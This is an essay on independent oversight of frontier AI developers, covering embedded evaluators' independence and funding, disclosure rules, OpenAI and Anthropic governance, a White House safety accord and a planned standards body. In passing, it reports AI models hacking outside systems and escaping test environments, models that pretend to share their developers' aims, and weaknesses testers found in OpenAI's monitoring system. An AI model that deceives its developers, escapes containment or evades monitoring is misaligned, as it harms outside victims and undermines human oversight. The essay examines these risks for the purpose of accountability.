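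Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report without redactions.

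Apollo faces an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

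OpenAI also controls whom Apollo talks to. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore could not warn the assessors about a manager without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

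The pilots with Apollo and Transluce end automatically after a few months, and OpenAI must agree to any extension. OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. METR's access to Anthropic also depends on the company's continued consent.

### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Evaluators had published their own demands two months before OpenAI's announcement. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR and Transluce, signed the 18 September open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions, on independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

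The letter demands the same access that a company's own highly privileged employees have, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. METR's access at Anthropic appears close to this. OpenAI's pilots provide much less, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The letter would let companies redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic could probably defend many of its redactions as protecting intellectual property, so a company could withhold a lot even under the Forum's terms. OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because it applies whether or not a particular result is sensitive. It also withholds results about the models that Apollo argues outsiders most need to examine.

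Evaluators should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. The letter does not forbid an ordinary fee. METR and Transluce go further and take no fee for this work. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may make models safer, but a team that helps OpenAI's researchers fix a model is poorly placed to judge the result.

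To protect evaluators from retaliation, the letter calls for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It does not specifically mention that a company can retaliate most easily by not inviting an evaluator back.

### Donors, friends and job talks

Most of what outsiders know about evaluators' ties to AI companies comes from the evaluators themselves. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses each year how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, though its policy allows them if it discloses the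 payment.

A non-profit that lost 38% of its revenue would probably have to lay people off, so these donors matter even if they never ask for anything. It is less clear which way any bias would run. Transluce is assessing OpenAI, whose employees gave it less than a fifth as much as employees of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. A donor at Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, or might have given because they worry about AI from every developer, including their own.

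METR has a stricter rule: it accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with some income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. The companies also let it use their models for free, through what METR calls significant free tokens.

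Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not financial independence. The tokens are worth millions of dollars, and some of METR's donations can be traced to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR grew out of an organisation that received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

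The social ties are better documented. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such friendships might have to withdraw from an audit. Nobody has shown that the friendships changed a METR finding, but cultural capture develops under these conditions, and a ban on company fees does not address them.

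Jobs may be a stronger temptation than donations because they benefit the individual evaluator. METR disclosed in its November report on Anthropic that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). Patent examiners favoured firms that later hired them, often before they had an offer. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but readers still can't tell which judgements that evaluator influenced. METR could have avoided this uncertainty by keeping the evaluator off the assessment.

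### One evaluator under two sets of rules

The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and includes a checklist of specific questions. Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist has large gaps. Evaluators must state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left such a job or are about to take one. He gives the example of a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and is credited in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That report covered OpenAI among other companies, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention the employee's recent job at OpenAI.

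Medical journals have had such rules for longer. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list their relationships over the previous 36 months with any organisation whose interests the article might affect. At the scientific journal PNAS, the period is 48 months.

Suppose Maya, an evaluator at a non-profit, is assessing a model made by company A. She left a job at A ten months ago and has sold her shares. Two years ago A's rival, company B, paid her for advice. She is discussing a new job at A, and her brother owns shares in the company. A charitable foundation whose founder is a large investor in A pays for the assessment.

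| Maya's situation | AEF-1 checklist | Medical journal form |
|---|---|---|
| Left A ten months ago | No disclosure, since she doesn't work there now | Disclosure |
| Advised B two years ago | No disclosure, for the same reason | Disclosure |
| Is discussing a job at A | No specific question | Covered only by a general question about other interests |
| Her brother's shares in A | No specific question; the shares of a spouse or dependant would count | Covered only by the general question |
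| The founder's shares in A | No disclosure | She names the foundation but not its founder's investments |

The two systems differ most clearly in the top two rows, where the journal's rules leave Maya no choice. In the next two rows she must use her judgement under either system, because AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. METR disclosed the job talks even though it could truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR also has a stricter test of its own, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would "have materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). A scrupulous evaluator would disclose much the same things under both systems. The checklist fails with evaluators who disclose only what a specific question requires, and readers most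 need to know about those evaluators.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not make donors reveal their stakes in AI companies. The bottom row suggests that the medical form would not solve this either, because it was designed for authors with direct ties to drug companies. The Forum would need to write a new rule, such as one requiring evaluators to ask their largest donors about investments in the companies being assessed.

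Even with full disclosure, Maya would still decide whether A's safeguards were good enough. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stronger rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects, and a tie to a competitor also counts. Under such a rule, Maya could explain how A trains its models but could not judge its safeguards. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods as well as conflict disclosures. A cooling-off period between assessing a company and working for it would address Maya's job talks more directly than disclosure, because it would delay any job that came of them.

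### A few people with no power to compel

Gyges has two further objections that would apply even to an evaluator with no ties at all. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom assess companies, while Anthropic employs thousands. For the November report, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to a single question for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. With $71 million, METR can hire more people, but it will still have to choose a few questions and leave the rest to the company.

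The other objection is that METR has no authority. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't send the supervisor away, whereas METR can only publish or leave. Amodei's comparison with banking is misleading, since a reader could easily conclude that someone inside Anthropic has the power to stop the company. Gyges goes further and calls the comparison a malicious lie, but the essay doesn't support that accusation about Amodei's motives.

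Evaluators make more modest claims for themselves. The Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, and Transluce writes that such evaluation cannot replace public accountability. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that even words such as "verifying" and "auditing" are premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. If she is right, evaluators are mostly judging ambiguous evidence, as people were in the accounting experiments when they became biased without noticing.

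The best argument for using evaluators with ties to AI companies is that skilled people are scarce. Anthropic requires evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, including when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. People usually learn this at an AI company or from people who work at one. As with the American drug committees, an AI evaluator that hired only people without such ties might lose more in expertise than it gained in neutrality. But scarcity doesn't justify every tie. METR could more easily do without one evaluator who has a job application pending than without everyone who has a friend at Anthropic.

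### Findings that companies did not want

Evaluators can also answer their critics by pointing to their published work. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. The company had relied on a small staff survey with badly designed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other information, including its own tests.

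In November METR challenged Anthropic again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related disagreement. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is good evidence for the value of embedded access, because an outsider could not have compared the two versions.

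METR has also publicly discussed OpenAI's failures. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony after the Hugging Face attack, covering the incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. In October, METR reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which one of its employees and one from another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found in three weeks of testing. OpenAI still chose METR as an embedded assessor in November.

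Neither case is a hard test of METR's independence. The attack was already public and had an outside victim, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet, and playing it down would have damaged METR's reputation. OpenAI also had a reason to want the monitoring weaknesses found, since it could then fix them. A harder test would be a serious problem that only the company and its evaluators knew about, and that the company wanted to keep quiet. METR's two reviews of Anthropic come closer, but in both METR accepted the company's overall view that the risk of catastrophe was low. That view may well have been correct, but because METR accepted it, the reviews don't show how METR would behave if it concluded that a company should withhold a profitable model.

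Bak-Coleman's argument about future access applies most strongly to an evaluator that takes no fees. Such an evaluator can survive financially if it displeases a company, but it can't study the company's next model without an invitation. Donors presumably support METR partly because it sees things that others can't, so losing access might eventually cost it donations. METR depends less on any one company than most evaluators do, since it has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This protection would weaken if several developers came to see METR as difficult to work with.

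OpenAI's pilots should provide some evidence. Apollo and METR are both looking for bad behaviour that arises in training, so readers can compare how severely they judge similar problems. Transluce will also list the requests that OpenAI refused. If OpenAI then renews the agreements with its harshest assessors on equal or better terms, the worry about future access will look exaggerated. If it drops them, it may have a legitimate reason, such as a security breach or poor work, but outsiders will need enough detail to judge that reason.

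## AI companies policing themselves

An outside evaluator can publish a damaging report or leave, but only a company's board can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give some of that power to people who don't answer to investors. In 2026 six large companies promised the White House they would submit to audits, and three of them began planning a body to set standards for the industry.

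### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity. Three of the six directors ran the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

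No investor had the legal power to overrule OpenAI's board. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Sutskever himself signed their letter. Altman's dismissal had also put in doubt a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many employees had hoped to sell shares. Within five days Altman had his job back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers.

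The board was independent of investors but depended on employees, who could leave and take most of the company's value with them. It made things worse by explaining so little that staff had to choose between a popular executive and an unspecified accusation. It may also have known too little about the company. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The episode showed that a board with every formal power over a company could still lose to the company's staff. The employees may have been right to oppose the dismissal. A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, that worries about safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who supervised it had joined the board as part of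 the deal that brought Altman back.

### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials have a duty to protect charitable assets. In October 2025 they let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

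The attorneys general attached conditions, including these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not join the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
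- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

At the end of 2025, the foundation had eight directors: Taylor (the chair), Altman, D'Angelo, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, computer scientist Zico Kolter, former NSA director Paul Nakasone, investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and lawyer Nicole Seligman. Summers had resigned that November. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had also joined by September 2026, according to a Chinese news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. D'Angelo is the only director left from the four who dismissed Altman.

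Of the foundation's eight members, only Kolter did not also sit on the company's board. If the foundation reviewed a decision by the company's directors, the other seven would be reviewing their own board's decision. Christiano's arrival would satisfy the condition on separate directors if he has stayed off the company's board. The other members could still easily outvote him and Kolter, but the two could at least object to a decision they had not already approved.

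OpenAI's foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose and remove one another. The attorneys general are the only outsiders with real power over it, because they could take it to court if it abandoned its mission or broke the conditions. But they rely mostly on OpenAI for information, and a court case about a dangerous model could easily continue after the danger has passed.

Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has the best-designed job in this arrangement, because he sees what the directors see and his committee can halt a release. The job's value depends on whether staff bring the committee bad news. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee's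 power to stop a release was of no use if those warnings never reached it, and if they did, the committee should explain why it didn't act on them.

OpenAI may also ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement's conditions if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, according to a critic quoted by Fortune (2026). Altman has put off a public offering until OpenAI can "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

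### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of its directors. The company describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

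None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trust's fields of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing sensible directors, but the trustees would depend on the company, or on evaluators such as METR, to tell them when a model had become dangerous.

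The trust can't stop a release itself. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the staff might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trust is not known to have ever removed a director. Shortly before the public offering, it had also given up its ability to outvote management by leaving one of its board seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan held three of these, and the fourth was vacant. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors held the other three seats. If the two sides had split three to three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the casting vote.

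*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that stockholders can also amend the trust, either together with the trustees or, if a large enough majority agrees, without the trustees' consent. The article presents the power to act without the trustees as a failsafe in case they behave badly, and says that the required majority grows over time. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still not public, as loops pointed out, so outsiders couldn't tell what majority could overrule the trustees.

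Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, as well as the co-founders and other existing shareholders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose |
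| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Public investors can therefore do very little to make Anthropic put profit first. The co-founders' Class F share lets them elect every director that the trust doesn't. If most of them can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of Class A, and it disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have been left at the company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

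The founders may also have gained influence over the trust itself. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule it. They are less likely than investors to use that power to demand faster growth regardless of the consequences, but they are the people the trust is supposed to check. On this reading, they could defeat the trust with a vote, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023.

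The founders also have much more money at stake than the trustees. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company based on other figures in Lichtenberg's article. That stake would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

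KSL also describes some weaker safeguards. Because the trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from the requirement that its nominating committee be independent, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust chose both members of the company's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. Once the founders' share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow a hostile takeover but also protect complacent directors.

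The offering makes Anthropic more open, because a listed company must publish regular reports and investors can sue if it misleads them. But the trust has no duty to publish its own findings, and the public may learn little from investor filings about why the trustees kept or replaced a director.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

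1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

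The design is sensible because a problem that one layer misses or hides can still reach the board through another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments, so the signatories had particular failures in mind. But the accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

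At first the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force and agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date they will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

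A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date to finish. On the reported terms, Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps comply by counting evaluators who already have access, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. Meta or Nvidia could also comply by hiring an accounting firm that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

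Each company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it. The same arrangement led to false pollution reports in Gujarat. The board committee is harder to dismiss, though not at every company. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so he could replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

The findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers sends them to the public or the government. The Super Intelligence Force has separately told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it can't punish a company that doesn't.

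Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty. A company that openly missed the deadline would probably face only embarrassment. A company that falsely claimed to have complied might get into trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chair attended the December meeting.

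### A standards body without a government above it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to decide what a competent AI audit is. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on the idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight.

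Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government involved. According to 李's account of that report, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly objected. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the draft lacked support within the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The resulting body would resemble FINRA, except that no public agency would supervise it and no law would require companies to join.

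The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and turn the companies' earlier promises into detailed standards. It would certify independent auditors and set their qualifications. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some wanted more tests than the US government's testing institute can run, but they had not agreed how to divide the work.

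Certifying auditors could be the Authority's most useful function, since it could stop a company from hiring someone incompetent, but it could also be the easiest to abuse. If the companies that pay for the Authority also control it, they could approve their own auditors, and an auditor who angered one of them might lose its certificate as well as a client. The auditors that the three companies must hire by 31 December will also probably start before anyone has certified them, because the companies hoped to launch the Authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

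The reported candidates for its senior posts show how few people the companies have to choose from. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a White House AI adviser until June 2026, and before that a partner at the AI investor Andreessen Horowitz. The article also names Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the candidates for leading posts, but says that some people on the list had not been formally approached.

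The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Christiano. METR assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes might advise the body that certifies her own organisation. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing institute, and was an Anthropic trustee until 2024. He knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but he could end up helping to write a standard, advising the government on tests against it and overseeing a company that has to meet it. Recusal would deal with some of these conflicts but would also remove him from many of the decisions where his knowledge is most useful.

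Nobody has announced how the Authority will raise its money. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote in July that industry should provide most of the funding for such a body, so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power. If the three founders paid equal shares and one resigned, the Authority would lose a third of its budget. The companies could avoid this by paying several years' costs in advance.

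Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his larger competitors writing them. Other opponents fear that the Authority will shut out developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The plan partly addresses this concern, because Meta and many of these developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments. But the Authority would set the criteria for which models need assessing, so its founders could later extend the requirement to their rivals. Exempting Meta also leaves a safety gap if its models are as dangerous as those the Authority covers.

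Bill Gates and former Meta executive Nick Clegg have also criticised self-regulation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an earlier industry group with similar aims, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and the three companies now think they need another body. Someone who had worked with the forum was sceptical for a different reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

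By late September, the companies had not set out who could dismiss the Authority's leaders, whether the Authority would publish its findings, or what it could do to a developer that broke its rules. The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

### The case for acting before the law does

The companies' best argument for policing themselves is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The White House accord gave companies about three months from signing to hire auditors. Congress is moving slowly and models are already breaking into other organisations' computers, so an imperfect audit in January may be more useful than a better one in 2030.

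Companies can also try measures that would be hard to write into law. Nobody yet knows how much access an evaluator needs, or which records show that a safety team is doing its job. If six companies try different methods, lawmakers can later require the ones that worked. The accord says its measures might eventually become law, and Amodei called it only "a start".

For this to happen, someone outside the companies has to learn what worked. If each auditor reports only to a board committee, Congress won't see the results of any of the six experiments. Voluntary action can also make a law less likely. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and a legislator who doesn't want to regulate could easily say the same.

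The argument from speed is also much stronger for measures that place a small burden on companies than for those that place a large one. An auditor's fee is trivial for these companies, while a long delay to a new model could let a competitor overtake them. Mowshowitz finds this distinction in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it will slow its research only if the rest of the industry slows too. Under the accord's four layers, companies should find and fix problems, but they don't have to hold back a model while they do so.

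## Rules that make overseers answerable

The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will report to committees of those companies' boards, and nobody outside the companies is responsible for checking the auditors' work. Governments have long had rules that make overseers answer to someone other than the organisation they check, but they wrote most of these rules for public bodies, and many are weaker than they appear.

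### Terms of office and dismissal

A fixed term lets an official finish an unpopular investigation. It protects her best if it outlasts the term of the politician who appointed her and nobody can dismiss her without proving a fault. American law used to give both protections to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who serve seven years. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

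In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who uses it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges its own cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which the majority counted as executive power.

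The majority defended the ruling as a gain in accountability, arguing that officials answer to the president, the president answers to voters, and voters know whom to blame. That argument holds for open dismissals like those at the FTC, but not for pressure that voters never hear about.

A federal agency that licensed laboratories or fined AI developers would almost certainly fall under the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a president could dismiss its head over an unwelcome decision. Governors of the Federal Reserve kept their protection from dismissal in a separate ruling the same day because of the bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists as an open question whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency's head appoints.

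For AI, the most useful legal argument is that some offices hold no executive power. The court mentioned an older case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of an institute that only tests models and publishes the results. No court has ruled on such an institute, and its head would probably lose the protection if Congress let the institute give orders to developers.

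The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. But a president who can dismiss members can also break a quorum. When Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, too few members remained to decide cases. A president could also weaken a supermajority rule by dismissing the minority members. The majority could then act alone if the law counted only occupied seats, or the agency might be unable to act if the law counted vacant seats too.

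A board can lose its quorum even if no one is dismissed. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees, including some who say their agency punished them for whistleblowing. It had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up.

### Money from a levy

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It is a private non-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't cut its funding after a bad inspection.

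The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can hold the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to account because it approves the board's budget. For 2026 it cut the budget by 9.4% to $362 million, the levy that funds the board by 18.4%, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, according to CFO Dive. The board had proposed a 20% pay cut. SEC chair Paul Atkins called the decision "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms (CFO Brew, 2026). The 2027 budget falls again, to $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about an eighth below the 2025 budget.

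These cuts don't prove that audit firms got their way. Thomson Reuters notes that the SEC had lost 15% of its own staff, and PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* argued that inspection staffing "could and should be reduced more". But a levy only stops the people an overseer inspects from cutting its funding directly. They can still lobby whoever sets the levy, and the levy on computing providers that Thomas proposes for AI would have the same weakness. Setting the budget for several years at a time would help, since a cut would then come too late to stop the investigation that provoked it.

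The PCAOB's staggered terms have not protected its members much either. The SEC has been able to dismiss them at will since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, and under Trump it has replaced all but one. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations have often changed the board.

### Recusal and waiting periods

Recusal works only if somebody can check that the official stood aside. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. His chief of staff also used to work there, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on a firm's appeal against an inspection finding.

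George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the board's ethics rules don't make clear whether the two men had to stand aside from Ernst & Young's inspection. Neither the board nor the SEC had said whether any of the three did. There is no evidence that they intervened. Adding a line to each report naming everyone who stood aside would have settled the question with little effort. Where the law allows waivers, as it did for David Sacks, the line could list those too.

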